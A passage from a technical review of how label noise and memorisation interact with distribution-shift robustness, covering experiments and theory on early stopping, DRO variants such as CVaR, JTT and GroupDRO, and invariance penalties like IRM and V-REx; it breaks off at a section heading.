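ColoredMNIST consists of handwritten digits in two classes, below five and five or above, with colours that are partly tied to the label. Small networks of different widths were trained on two sets of digits, one with 35% of the colours tied to the label and one with 70%, then tested on digits with clean labels and 10% of the colours tied to the label. Networks with higher in-distribution accuracy also had higher out-of-distribution accuracy when the noise rate was low, but lower out-of-distribution accuracy when it was high.

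Memorisation may not be the whole reason. Sanyal and colleagues say they flipped the labels first and then chose colours to go with them. If the colours followed the flipped labels, the noise made a digit's shape a worse predictor of its label, while colour predicted the label as well as before. A network would then do better in training by relying on colour, even if it memorised nothing.

The satellite experiment is larger. It uses FMoW-CS, a dataset of images of smokestacks, places of worship and other objects, in which the type of object is linked to the region of the world. Sanyal and colleagues used five of the 30 types, kept the link in 90% of the training images and added label noise at a rate of 0.5. With five classes, the task can still be learned at that rate if the errors are evenly spread. They trained about 400 models, starting from pretrained networks of several sizes. The shifted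 test images came from a later period and did not have the artificial link to region.

Among models that had fitted every noisy label, those with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. The relation was positive with clean labels, and positive but weaker among models that were trained on noisy labels but had not fitted them all. When Sanyal and colleagues kept the noise but removed the spurious link between region and label, there was almost no relation. So on these images, the negative relation required both the noise and the spurious link.

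This result supports only limited conclusions. Half the labels were wrong, far more than in most curated datasets, and the spurious link was artificial and strong. Models that stopped short of interpolation also differed from the others in width and in how strongly training penalised large weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memorisation. The plots compare two scores of the same model, trained on noisy labels, so they don't directly test whether the procedures that did best under shift with clean labels were the ones that did worst with noisy labels.

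### Memorising without any wrong labels

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) helps to explain why the spurious feature matters so much. It describes a model that first learns the spurious feature, because that feature predicts most training labels correctly. If each example also has features of its own, the model can memorise the exceptions one by one and reach zero loss without relying on the true signal. Without such features, the model can fit the exceptions only by learning the signal, and it then generalises well.

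All of this can happen even when every label is correct. For example, the standard network of Sagawa and colleagues fitted every training photograph in Waterbirds but still did poorly on its worst group. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces failures of this kind to a small set of neurons that memorise the exceptions. Wrong labels give a model more examples to memorise and also make the true signal a less reliable predictor in training.

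### Evidence from other groups

No one seems to have independently repeated the satellite experiment, but Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks*, found a similar split at much lower noise rates. They pretrained image networks on ImageNet with 0% to 30% of the labels flipped, and others on 15 million captioned pictures with some captions swapped. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its features for new tasks with no added noise.

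With 5% or 10% noise in the pretraining labels, average accuracy on 14 in-distribution tasks rose slightly. Out-of-distribution accuracy fell with any amount of noise and kept falling as the noise increased. The networks pretrained on noisy labels spread their features over more dimensions, which Chen and colleagues attribute partly to fitting the noise. This agrees with the account that networks store wrong labels in nuisance features. Nobody chose the test sets to work against a particular model. However, the study compares noise rates, so it can't be used to determine which training procedure tolerates noise best.

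Direct comparisons of procedures give mixed results. The reversal that Wang and colleagues found on TerraIncognita fits Sanyal and colleagues' account, but the stable order on OfficeHome does not support it. On VLCS, Wang and colleagues compared ERM, ERM++, PLM (a method for noisy labels) and their own method, and the four ranked in the same order on ID and OOD accuracy.

A negative relation between ID and OOD accuracy does not prove that a model has memorised noise either. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found negative relations on several datasets and warn that researchers who select models by ID accuracy will miss those that perform best under distribution shift. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, show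 that a positive relation can arise from pooling very different test examples alone. Plots of ID against OOD accuracy therefore need a matched run with clean labels, which Sanyal and colleagues included.

### Adversarial inputs

The evidence that memorised wrong labels do harm is stronger for adversarial inputs, which are close to shifts chosen against a model's own weights. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) took one picture of a handwritten 0 and one of a 1, made 4,000 training images by adding random pixel noise to them, and flipped some of the labels. When the pixel noise was weak, the network could not tell the copies apart well enough to memorise the flipped labels, and it made few errors of any kind. With stronger pixel noise, it fitted every label, and over a range of label noise rates its error on adversarial inputs jumped while ordinary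 test error stayed close to zero. Most of the successful adversarial inputs lay near mislabelled training images.

Paleka and Sanyal prove that any model that interpolates noisy labels, whatever its architecture, becomes vulnerable to adversarial attack given enough training data. If N small balls cover all possible inputs and a fraction η of labels are wrong, somewhat more than 8N/η training examples are enough. So many inputs then lie close to a mislabelled example that an attacker can change the prediction for at least a quarter of all inputs. But N is extremely large for images. For handwritten digits, the theorem would need around 10^784 examples, while the effect already appears with 50,000. Paleka and Sanyal conclude that the way networks fit isolated points must make them more vulnerable than the theorem requires.

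*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion even where the true model is robust. But the training method matters. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) studied adversarial training, in which the model trains on inputs altered to raise its loss. They prove that a linear classifier trained this way can fit noisy labels and still achieve near-optimal error on both ordinary and adversarial inputs, if the alterations are moderate.

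The harm from wrong labels also depends on the kind of noise. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on a set of human labels for CIFAR-10, about 9% of which are wrong. These networks were almost as robust to adversarial inputs as networks trained on the original labels, while random flips at the same rate reduced robustness more. Paleka and Sanyal attribute the difference to people mostly mislabelling unusual images, because a memorised error about an unusual image affects few others.

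That is less reassuring when the test data shift. Suppose 1% of training images are of an unusual kind, and the model gets half of that kind wrong because it memorised wrong labels. This adds half a percentage point to the ID error. If the unusual kind makes up half of the images at a new site, the same failure rate adds 25 points to the error there.

### Rare examples look like wrong labels

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a model may need to memorise some labels to get close to the best possible accuracy. By his definition, a training procedure memorises an example's label if the trained model predicts that label when the example is in the training set, but probably would not if the example were left out. This applies to the mislabelled duck and also to a correctly labelled photograph of a rare breed of duck that appears nowhere else in the training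 set.

Large datasets contain many such one-off examples, and the test data contain others of the same rare kinds. If 5% of test images belong to kinds that appear only once in the training set, a procedure that ignores one-off examples may get most of that 5% wrong. A procedure can't memorise only the useful ones either. The review *SoK* (2023) explains that a mislabelled example and a useful example of a rare kind are statistically indistinguishable during training.

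When labels are clean, a procedure that memorises well learns the rare kinds, which raises its OOD accuracy if the shift makes those kinds common. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) adds that memorised rare examples can help with new combinations of familiar features. When labels are noisy, the same procedure also stores errors about common kinds, where it should have ignored the odd example. It could therefore score highest on a shift benchmark and still lose more accuracy than its rivals on corrupted data. It also matters what the model memorises about a rare example, because other birds of the same kind share the bird's shape but not the grain of the photograph.

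Adversarial training illustrates the trade-off. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. Ordinary training fitted all of them. Adversarial training left 997 training images misclassified, and 994 of these had random labels. But MNIST has 60,000 training images, so about 8,000 labels must have been wrong, and adversarial training still fitted most of them. On natural data it also failed to fit unusual images with correct labels, and it misclassified similar test images. As they strengthened the alterations used in training, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on unaltered test images fell from 95.3% to 92.8% and then to 81.6%.

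### Stopping before the model fits every label

If the harm comes from memorised labels, one remedy is to stop training before the model fits them. Early stopping relies on networks learning common patterns before exceptions. In the experiment with the two digits, after 20 iterations the network separated the correctly labelled images well but had not yet fitted the wrong labels. By iteration 160 it had fitted the wrong labels too, and many more adversarial inputs succeeded.

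Theory supports early stopping for simple models. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) study high-dimensional data with partly random labels. Early-stopped training needs polynomially many examples to get close to the lowest possible error rate, while any interpolating model needs exponentially many. *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (2026) likewise finds that error falls during training, then rises as the model approaches interpolation.

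But models don't always learn wrong labels last. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained language models on tasks such as addition with some false answers, for example 3012 + 2473 = 7143. The models learned to add before they memorised the false answers, and they still solved new problems almost perfectly at the end of training. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) found the opposite order in small networks trained on modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around, like hours on a clock) with heavy label noise. These networks memorised noisy labels faster than clean ones, so stopping early would have kept the errors and lost the rule. The fully trained networks contained the rule, but the memorised labels suppressed it in their output. By extracting it, Liu and Lu reached near-perfect test accuracy even with 80% noise.

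The most direct challenge comes from Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*. They trained networks to tell 2,800 cats from 2,800 dogs and added 1,400 pictures of cars, each labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. Accuracy on new cats and dogs eventually fell as small or shallow networks memorised the cars, but in large, deep networks it was highest after they had fitted every random label. The results were similar when the random labels were on pictures of cats and dogs instead of cars, and under several other training recipes.

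They also solve a simpler model exactly. It is a kernel method, which compares new inputs with the training examples using a fixed measure of similarity. Let a be the strength of the part of this measure that learns the shared rule, b the strength of the part that can store individual labels, and r the share of labels that are random. Early stopping helps only if

a/b > 1/√(π/(2(1 − r)²) − 1).

The right-hand side is about 1.03 when 10% of labels are random and 0.44 when half are, so early stopping helps in more cases as the noise grows. If b is large enough, the model can store the random labels without disturbing the rule, and training to the end is best. Even when early stopping helps, it gains only a few tenths of a percentage point in the case they map.

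All of these tests used new images from the same source as the training data, so they don't contradict the satellite results, in which the damage appeared under shift. But they do make the remedy harder to apply. In a large network, ID validation accuracy may keep improving until the network has fitted every wrong label, so it wouldn't show when to stop, even if OOD accuracy had already started to fall. Neither group tracked both accuracies during training, so it is unknown how often this happens.

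## Training methods that give more weight to hard examples

Ordinary training (ERM) gives every example the same weight, so a small group, such as the 1.2% of Waterbirds training images that show waterbirds on land, has little influence on the result. Giving more weight to examples with a high loss can help such a group, because a model that relies on the background will have high losses on waterbirds on land. This doesn't require anyone to record which group each image belongs to. But mislabelled images also tend to have high losses, so they get more weight too.

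The usual loss for a classifier is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the label. Suppose a model gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.95 for a clear picture of a duck. The loss is 0.05 if the label is right and 3.0 if it has been changed to "landbird". A correctly labelled waterbird on land, to which the model gives a probability of 0.2, has a loss of 1.6. A method that gives extra weight to examples with high loss will therefore select the mislabelled duck before the bird it was meant to help.

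### Training on the worst fraction of the data

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) replaces the average loss with the highest average loss that any permitted reweighting of the training data can produce. One common version, conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), caps each example's weight at 1/α times its normal value. The reweighting with the highest average loss then puts all the weight on the fraction α of examples with the highest losses. With 1,000 examples and α = 0.2, the 200 hardest count five times as much as usual and the other 800 don't count at all.

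Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, give the objective in a form that is easier to compute:

CVaR_α(f) = min over t of { t + (1/α) E[max(ℓ(f(x), y) − t, 0)] }.

The best threshold t is the loss that a share α of the examples exceed, and only those examples affect the gradient. Zhai and colleagues also study χ²-DRO, in which an example's weight grows with the distance between its loss and the threshold.

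CVaR is appealing under distribution shift because it limits the average loss of any group that makes up at least a share α of the data. CVaR is the average loss on the worst α of the data, and no group of that size or larger can have a higher average. Lowering CVaR therefore lowers the limit for every such group, including groups that nobody has thought of.

### How wrong labels fill the weighted data

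The guarantee covers the mislabelled examples as well, since they are also a group. If a share η of the labels are wrong and each example can have at most 1/α times its normal weight, then wrong labels can make up as much as

min(1, η/α)

of the weighted data. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.2, up to half of what the model learns from is wrong, compared with a tenth under ERM. The limit is reached when all the mislabelled examples are among the hardest 20%, which is likely once the model classifies most clear images correctly.

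The bound also implies that CVaR can tolerate less noise when α is lowered to protect a smaller group. To guarantee protection for waterbirds on land, α would have to be about 0.012, and a noise rate of 1.2% could then fill all of the weighted data with wrong labels.

A short calculation shows what this does to a model. Suppose every photograph is clear, the model can't memorise individual images, and it gives each true label the same probability q, which is at least one half. The flipped labels have the higher loss, so for η below α,

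CVaR = (η/α)(−ln(1 − q)) + (1 − η/α)(−ln q).

The CVaR loss is lowest at q = 1 − η/α if η is less than half of α, and at q = ½ otherwise. At η = 0.1, ERM would give q = 0.9, while CVaR with α = 0.2 gives q = ½, which means both labels are equally likely for every photograph. At η = 0.05, CVaR gives q = 0.75, which still produces the right answer but with much less confidence than ERM.

Memorising the wrong labels until every loss is close to zero could avoid this problem in a large network. But the weights would then have little effect, so the gain under shift would disappear too. Setlur and colleagues (2023) note in *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* that reweighting changes little once a network interpolates, so researchers combine it with early stopping or strong penalties on large parameters. These measures keep losses high enough for the weights to matter, both for rare groups and for wrongly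 labelled examples.

"Just Train Twice" (JTT) is a simpler method with the same weakness. It first trains a deliberately limited model by ERM and lists the training examples whose labels this model fails to predict. It then trains a second model, giving the listed examples several times the weight of the others. Suppose the first model predicts the true class of nearly every mislabelled example and misclassifies 5% of the correctly labelled ones. At 10% noise, the list then contains about 100 mislabelled and 45 correctly labelled examples out of every 1,000 training examples. If each listed example counts 20 times, the mislabelled examples make up about 53% of the total weight.

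### The gain with clean labels

Setlur and colleagues compared these methods without added noise. The first three columns give worst-group accuracy, and the last gives average accuracy on Camelyon17, where the test images come from a hospital not represented in the training data. The restricted method, explained below, is their own.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
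| ERM | 71.0 | 46.9 | 57.2 | 70.6 |
| CVaR | 75.5 | 64.7 | 60.2 | 66.8 |
| JTT | 86.6 | 81.3 | 69.4 | 66.3 |
| Restricted DRO (linear version) | 86.4 | 80.4 | 68.9 | 71.2 |
| GroupDRO | 91.1 | 88.4 | 70.0 | 68.5 |

JTT makes large gains on rare groups (34 points on CelebA), but at the new hospital both JTT and CVaR score about four points below ERM. This makes sense, because reweighting the training data can't add images from a hospital that isn't in it.

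JTT needs no group labels for training, but its gains also depend on having them in the validation data for tuning. When Setlur and colleagues chose the settings by average validation accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell to 62.7% on Waterbirds and 42.1% on CelebA.

### Experiments with flipped labels

Zhai and colleagues ran the most direct test of the mechanism on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants used to predict who will reoffend within two years. They trained a small network on 5,049 examples by ERM, CVaR and χ²-DRO, and measured average accuracy and the worst accuracy among four overlapping groups defined by race and sex. On the original data, both DRO methods scored below ERM, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training even though their training objective fell steadily.

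The researchers then removed likely outliers by training a model with ERM, deleting the 200 examples with the highest loss, and repeating this until they had deleted 1,000. On the remaining 4,049 examples, both DRO methods became accurate and stable. Finally, the researchers flipped 20% of the labels in this cleaned dataset. ERM's accuracy barely changed, while both DRO methods became unstable again and much less accurate. The paper shows these results only as curves, without summary figures for the size of the drop.

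The flipping step is good evidence because only the labels changed. The removal step is harder to interpret because ERM is only about 69% accurate on COMPAS, so many of the deleted examples were probably correctly labelled people whose behaviour was hard to predict. If so, the problem extends beyond mislabelling, because CVaR can't distinguish a wrong label from an outcome that the available features don't explain.

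COMPAS is also a poor example of a gain followed by a loss, because DRO did not beat ERM on the original data. With the best model from each run, worst-group accuracy on that data was 68.8% for ERM, 68.2% for CVaR and 67.3% for χ²-DRO.

Setlur and colleagues tested Waterbirds and CelebA, two datasets where the gain is real. They added random label noise to the training sets at several rates and compared worst-group accuracy. With clean labels, JTT and their restricted method score almost the same, as the table shows. With noise, the restricted method scored much higher than JTT and CVaR on both datasets. Two methods with almost the same score on a shift benchmark can therefore differ greatly in noise robustness. In a separate simulation, JTT put most of its extra weight on mislabelled points and memorised them through nuisance features, then relied on the spurious feature for the remaining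 points.

*Modeling the Q-Diversity in a Min-max Play Game for Robust Optimization* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results on MultiNLI, a text dataset where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "not" are a spurious feature because they are common in contradictions. With clean labels, JTT's worst-group accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 67.9% for ERM. With randomly flipped labels, JTT did poorly even at a low noise rate, though the paper again shows this only in a plot.

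In *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios*, Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2022) compared two kinds of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). Nonparametric DRO sets each example's weight directly from its loss, while parametric DRO uses a second neural network to compute the weight from the text and its label. The researchers used film reviews in which the word "so" at the start is a spurious feature, and replaced each training label with a random one at probabilities from 0 to 0.5. At a probability of 0.1, average accuracy fell by about 20 points, from roughly 85% to 65%, for the nonparametric methods and by about 5 points for the parametric one.

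The drop is striking because, with two classes, only about 5% of the labels were actually wrong. As the noise increased, the accuracy of the nonparametric methods quickly approached 50% in every group, which is what the calculation with q predicts.

However, the way Michel and colleagues picked their models may have contributed. From each run they kept the model with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. In their main experiment with clean labels, ERM got only 2% of the worst group right, so a model that guessed at random would have scored far higher on this measure. They may therefore have selected models close to guessing when better ones were available. All methods fell to chance level at a replacement probability of 0.5, where only a quarter of the labels are wrong, which also suggests that something besides the weights contributed to the drop.

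These experiments cover tabular, image and text data, and the effect has the same direction in all of them. However, they all use random label flips, and none reports a full set of scores at each noise rate, so they establish the direction of the effect much better than its size.

### Weighting known groups

GroupDRO applies the same idea to groups that someone has labelled in advance. It minimises the highest average loss of any group,

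max over g of E[ℓ(f(x), y) | group g],

and in practice it keeps a weight for each group, which it multiplies at every step by a factor that grows with the group's loss. All examples in a group get the same weight. If q_g is the weight of group g and η_g its noise rate, wrong labels make up the sum of q_g·η_g over all groups. When every group has the same noise rate η, this sum is η whatever the weights are, just as under ERM. In the experiments by Qiao and Low on Waterbirds+, GroupDRO indeed lost about as much accuracy to noise as ERM did.

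This protection fails when the groups differ in noise. *Focus on the Common Good* (Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi, 2021) simulated three groups that all follow the same rule, with 450, 450 and 100 training examples, and flipped 20% of the labels in the first. Even a model that learns the rule perfectly can't get its average loss on the first group below about 0.50 unless it memorises the flipped labels, but its loss on the other two can get close to zero. GroupDRO therefore trained only on the first group and made no use of the 550 examples in the two clean groups.

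The damage was moderate. In a version with handwritten digits and a larger network, GroupDRO reached 85.9% accuracy on the worst group, against 88.8% for a method by Piratla and colleagues that made better use of the clean groups. GroupDRO still learned the right rule from the worse data because most labels in the noisy group were correct, but it would learn the wrong rule if most of a group's labels were wrong.

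That can happen at surprisingly low noise rates if the groups are defined by the labels themselves. In Waterbirds, the largest group, landbirds on land, has about 3,500 training images, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56. Suppose 10% of the labels are flipped before the groups are formed. About 350 landbirds on land would then be recorded as waterbirds on land, alongside about 50 real ones, so nearly 90% of the smallest group would be mislabelled. GroupDRO would put heavy weight on this group and push the model towards calling landbirds on land "waterbirds". Qiao and Low avoided this problem by adding noise to environments they had already formed, but someone with a noisy dataset may have no true labels to form groups from.

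Piratla and colleagues found that GroupDRO did worse than ERM in four of five comparisons on real datasets from the WILDS benchmark. Unequal noise between groups is one possible reason, but they didn't measure it, and some gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. On Camelyon17, for example, GroupDRO averaged 68.4% and ERM 70.3%, with standard deviations of about 7 points.

Their own method trains mainly on groups whose updates also reduce the loss of the other groups. A noisy group gets less weight because learning its wrong labels doesn't help the other groups. The method keeps the gain on rare groups, with worst-group accuracies of 88.9% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA, compared with 85.0% and 86.1% for GroupDRO. However, it needs group labels for all the training data and assumes that the groups share a rule the model can learn.

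### Discarding the highest losses

Zhai and colleagues propose DORO, a fix for methods that don't use group labels. In each batch, it discards the fraction ε of examples with the highest losses and applies CVaR or χ²-DRO to the rest. This assumes that mislabelled examples have higher losses than examples from rare groups and that ε is at least as large as the noise rate.

The first assumption often holds for clear images, like the duck and the waterbird on land at the start of this section. But if the model relies so heavily on the background that it gives the waterbird's correct label a probability of 0.02, the bird's loss is 3.9 and DORO discards it before the mislabelled duck. Blond men, the rarest group in CelebA, make up less than 1% of the training images, so discarding just the 1% of images with the highest loss could remove all of them.

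DORO increased the gain under shift. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 53.9% for ERM, 66.4% for CVaR and 72.2% for CVaR with DORO. On CivilComments, the figures were 64.6%, 63.9% and 68.0%, though with wide error bars. With α fixed on CelebA, the best ε was 0.005, and higher values eventually reduced worst-group accuracy. Zhai and colleagues used validation data with known groups to choose both α and ε. Their COMPAS plots show DORO only on the original labels, so they don't establish that it works when 20% of labels are flipped.

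The theory offers limited reassurance at such rates. Zhai and colleagues prove that the worst group's average loss is at most three times DORO's objective or

(3σ/α)√(ε/(1 − ε)),

whichever is larger, where σ is an upper limit on the root-mean-square loss. But a group that makes up a share α of the data can't have an average loss above σ/√α anyway. With α = 0.2, the bound is therefore uninformative unless ε is below about 2%.

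### Restricting the weights to simple groups

Setlur and colleagues limit which examples the method can give more weight. The part of the procedure that sets the weights, which DRO researchers call the adversary, is a linear function or small network here. It takes the model's internal features and the label as input, and a penalty keeps it simple. It can raise the weight of images labelled waterbird that have a land background, but it should not be able to pick out a scattered set of individual images.

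The method therefore assumes that rare groups share a simple feature and that mislabelled examples do not. This seems true of random errors, but the adversary also receives the label as input. Once the model's features separate the two kinds of bird well, the adversary can select exactly the mislabelled images with a simple rule, "labelled waterbird but looks like a landbird". Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that the model would end up memorising the wrong labels if the adversary could separate them cleanly. Errors with a visible pattern, such as the low-contrast images that Islam and colleagues' classifiers labelled "cat", would be even easier to select. So the protection depends on the strength of the penalty, which Setlur and colleagues tuned using known groups.

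The parametric DRO of Michel and colleagues works in a similar way, and it helped under shift as well as under noise. On the film reviews with clean labels, its worst-group accuracy was 50.7%, compared with 28.1% for the best nonparametric version. On CelebA, the figures were 55.8% and 43.3%. Michel and colleagues also found that the rare group made up 26% of the top 10% of reviews by weight, but only 9% of the top 10% by loss.

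Part of the protection seems to come from limiting how long the adversary trains. In a small simulation, Michel and colleagues gave the adversary extra training steps between classifier updates. Worst-group accuracy fell, and it fell further with larger adversaries. They suggest that a well-trained adversary selects the same high-loss examples as nonparametric DRO.

Wu, Zheng and colleagues likewise train a network to assign examples to groups, then blend examples from different groups to make the rare ones more varied. Their method reached 77.7% on the worst group of MultiNLI with clean labels, and it still beat ERM and GroupDRO when labels were flipped at random. In all three studies, the method that selected groups instead of individual high-loss examples did at least about as well as its rivals under shift, and better under noise. This suggests that the conflict between the two kinds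 of robustness comes from choosing examples by loss alone and is not inherent in DRO.

### Guarantees when an opponent corrupts the data

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) give a stricter guarantee in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*. They let an opponent inspect the clean training set and replace a share ε of the examples with anything. Their version of DRO considers test data produced by moving the clean data a limited average distance, instead of reweighting it. For the models they study, this is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on large parameters, so it doesn't tend to concentrate on high-loss examples. The algorithm also replaces a key average over the training examples with an estimate that a few extreme examples can't change much.

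Li and colleagues prove that, given enough data, the result is within a constant times √ε of the best achievable worst-case loss. Halving this bound therefore requires reducing the corruption to a quarter. The guarantee applies to models with a linear score and a convex loss that doesn't rise too steeply, and it assumes that the clean inputs have limited variance. Deep networks trained from scratch don't fit these conditions. The protection under shift also covers only small changes to the inputs, and doesn't specifically help with groups such as waterbirds on land.

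### Reweighting by a small trusted set

If someone can check a few hundred or a few thousand examples carefully, a training procedure can use them to judge the rest. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, first train a network by ERM on most of the training data and then freeze everything except its last layer. They retrain that layer on a held-out tenth of the training data and adjust the weight of each held-out example according to its effect on a trusted set with correct labels and known groups. For a trusted group with average loss R, they estimate the effect of raising example i's weight as

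−∇R · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ_i,

where ∇R and ∇ℓ_i are the gradients of the two losses and H describes the curvature of the training loss. If the result is positive, the example makes the trusted group's loss worse and its weight goes down. A high loss no longer earns an example extra weight unless learning from it also helps the trusted groups.

With clean labels, the method keeps its gain under distribution shift, with worst-group accuracies of 92.9% on Waterbirds, 87.0% on CelebA and 78.5% on MultiNLI. GroupDRO, which needs group labels for the whole training set, reaches 91.4%, 88.9% and 77.7%. When Qiao and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the held-out labels in Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly. The method gave almost all mislabelled images from the rare groups a weight near zero.

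This is the best result under heavy noise among the repairs, but it also comes from the easiest test. Qiao and colleagues describe flipping labels only in the held-out tenth, so the network had already learned its features from clean labels. Zhu and colleagues also found that noise does little harm in that situation. The trusted set may also account for much of the result. A simpler method, DFR, retrains the last layer directly on trusted data and doesn't use the held-out examples, so flipping their labels couldn't affect it. It equals the new method on Waterbirds, at 92.9%, and beats it on CelebA, at 88.3%. The reweighted examples made a clear difference only on text, where DFR reached 74.7% on MultiNLI.

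## Training methods that penalise features which change between domains

Reweighting methods can improve accuracy under distribution shift but lose that gain when labels are wrong. By contrast, IRM and V-REx resist noise in theory and on coloured digits, but they do not consistently outperform ERM on real photographs.

### What the penalties measure

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses photographs of cows and camels as its example, with the landscape as the spurious feature. If 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand in green pasture, and 90% of those in another, pooling the photographs hides this difference. Treating the two countries as separate environments shows that the background is unreliable, because its link with the label changes while a cow's shape predicts the label equally well in both.

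IRM's requirement that one classifier be the best choice in every environment is hard to enforce directly, so the practical version, IRMv1, minimises

Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ (dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ],

where R_e is the average loss in environment e and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Φ gives each input a score φ, called the logit, and σ(φ) = 1/(1 + e^−φ) turns it into the probability of label 1. If the slope in brackets isn't zero, that environment would have a lower loss with more confident or less confident predictions.

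In a two-class task where a quarter of the labels are wrong, a digit's shape predicts 75% of the recorded labels in both environments, while its colour predicts 90% in one and 80% in the other. A model that uses only colour, with 85% confidence, has a total loss of 0.85 over the two environments. A model that uses only shape, with 75% confidence, has a total loss of 1.12, so ERM selects the colour model. With λ = 100, the colour model also has an IRMv1 penalty of 1.50, because it is underconfident in the first environment and overconfident in the second. The shape model's penalty is zero. A colour model can avoid the penalty only by giving both labels almost equal probability, which raises its loss to about 1.38.

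V-REx adds λ times the variance of the losses across environments to the average loss. In the example, the colour model's losses are 0.34 and 0.51, and the shape model's are 0.56 in both environments. The V-REx objective is 1.17 for the colour model and 0.56 for the shape model.

Both results depend on the noise rate being the same in every environment. If 10% of labels were wrong in one environment and 20% in the other, shape would predict 90% of labels in the first and 80% in the second, and these methods penalise colour for the same kind of change. Real collections can differ far more. Wang and colleagues inspected the four photo collections in VLCS and found doubtful labels on about 60% of the images in LabelMe, but on only one of 1,415 in Caltech101. Most of the doubtful images show a second object, such as a car in a picture labelled "person".

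### How noise tips ordinary training towards the background

In the digit example, ERM would rely on colour even with unlimited data. Qiao and Low show that noise can also make ERM rely more on a spurious feature even when the true signal predicts better, provided the model can memorise. They analyse a linear classifier with many more nuisance features than training examples. The signal separates the clean classes perfectly, while the spurious feature agrees with the true label in a fraction γ of the examples. They then flip a fraction η of the labels at random.

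A classifier that uses the signal has to memorise the ηn mislabelled examples, while one that uses the spurious feature has to memorise n(1 − γ + (2γ − 1)η) examples. With n = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, the first memorises 0 examples and the second 10 when the labels are clean, compared with 250 and 255 when η = 0.25. The difference halves because some of the ten exceptions now have wrong labels that match the spurious feature.

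Both classifiers can fit every training label, so the training loss can't decide between them. But gradient descent on such data tends towards the solution with the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares. Let ‖w_inv‖² be the part of that sum needed to use the signal, ‖w_spu‖² the part needed to use the spurious feature, and C the average cost of memorising one example. Theorem 4.2 states that, with high probability, the spurious solution has the smaller weights overall if

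‖w_inv‖² − ‖w_spu‖² ≥ n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)C.

As η rises from 0 to 0.25 in the example, the threshold on the right falls from 10C to 5C. Noise therefore changes which solution is smaller only if the gap on the left lies between those values. If the gap is wider, the spurious solution is already smaller on clean labels, and if it is narrower, the signal solution is still smaller at 25% noise.

The theorem compares two extreme classifiers, and one that mixes the signal with the spurious feature may have smaller weights than either. The theorem therefore gives a reason to doubt that ERM will rely on the signal alone, but it doesn't predict how accurate the trained model will be. Qiao and Low checked the direction of the effect in a simulation with 1,000 examples and 3,000 nuisance features. With clean labels, the model was almost perfect even on the rare groups. As label noise increased, its error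 rose much faster on those groups than on the common ones.

### A barrier to memorising, not a ceiling

To explain why IRMv1 might resist noise, Qiao and Low compare its gradient with the ordinary one. For a single example with logit φ and label y, the IRMv1 gradient equals the ordinary gradient multiplied by

α(φ) = 1 + 2λφ[σ(φ) + φσ(φ)(1 − σ(φ)) − y].

When α is negative, a training step makes the recorded label less likely. Substituting y = 1 and λ = 100 gives these values:

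| Logit φ | Probability given to the label | α(φ) |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4.7% | 654 |
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 62% | −25 |
| 1 | 73% | −13 |
| 1.3 | 79% | 2.2 |
| 2 | 88% | 37 |

The sign changes at logits of about 0.0101 and 1.26, or probabilities of 50.3% and 78%. The upper logit approaches 1.28 as λ grows. Below this range, the penalty speeds up training towards the label, even if the label is wrong. Within the range, training moves the prediction away from the label. Above it, the penalty again pushes the prediction strongly towards the label.

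The IRMv1 objective has the same shape. For this one example, it is 0.69 at a logit of 0, rises to about 8.0 near 1.28, and drops to 0.12 at a logit of 5. Fully memorising the example therefore gives a lower objective than staying undecided at a logit of 0, but small training steps may not get past the peak between them.

The calculation has a more serious limit. It treats one example at a time, and correct labels face the same barrier as wrong ones, so it can't explain why IRM would block only the wrong ones. The real penalty squares the average slope over a whole environment, where positive and negative slopes cancel. For example, if 25% of labels are wrong and a model gives every true class a probability of 75%, each logit has a size of about 1.1, well inside the barrier, but the average slope is zero and so is the penalty.

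With m environments, V-REx multiplies the gradient from environment i by (1/m)[2λ(R_i − R̄) + 1], where R_i is that environment's loss and R̄ is the average loss. The multiplier is negative if the environment's loss is more than 1/(2λ) below the average, which is 0.005 at λ = 100. Memorising a wrong label lowers the loss only in the environment that contains it. This can make the multiplier negative, so training may later undo the memorisation. But if a model memorises labels equally fast in every environment, the losses fall together and the multipliers don't change.

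### The coloured digits

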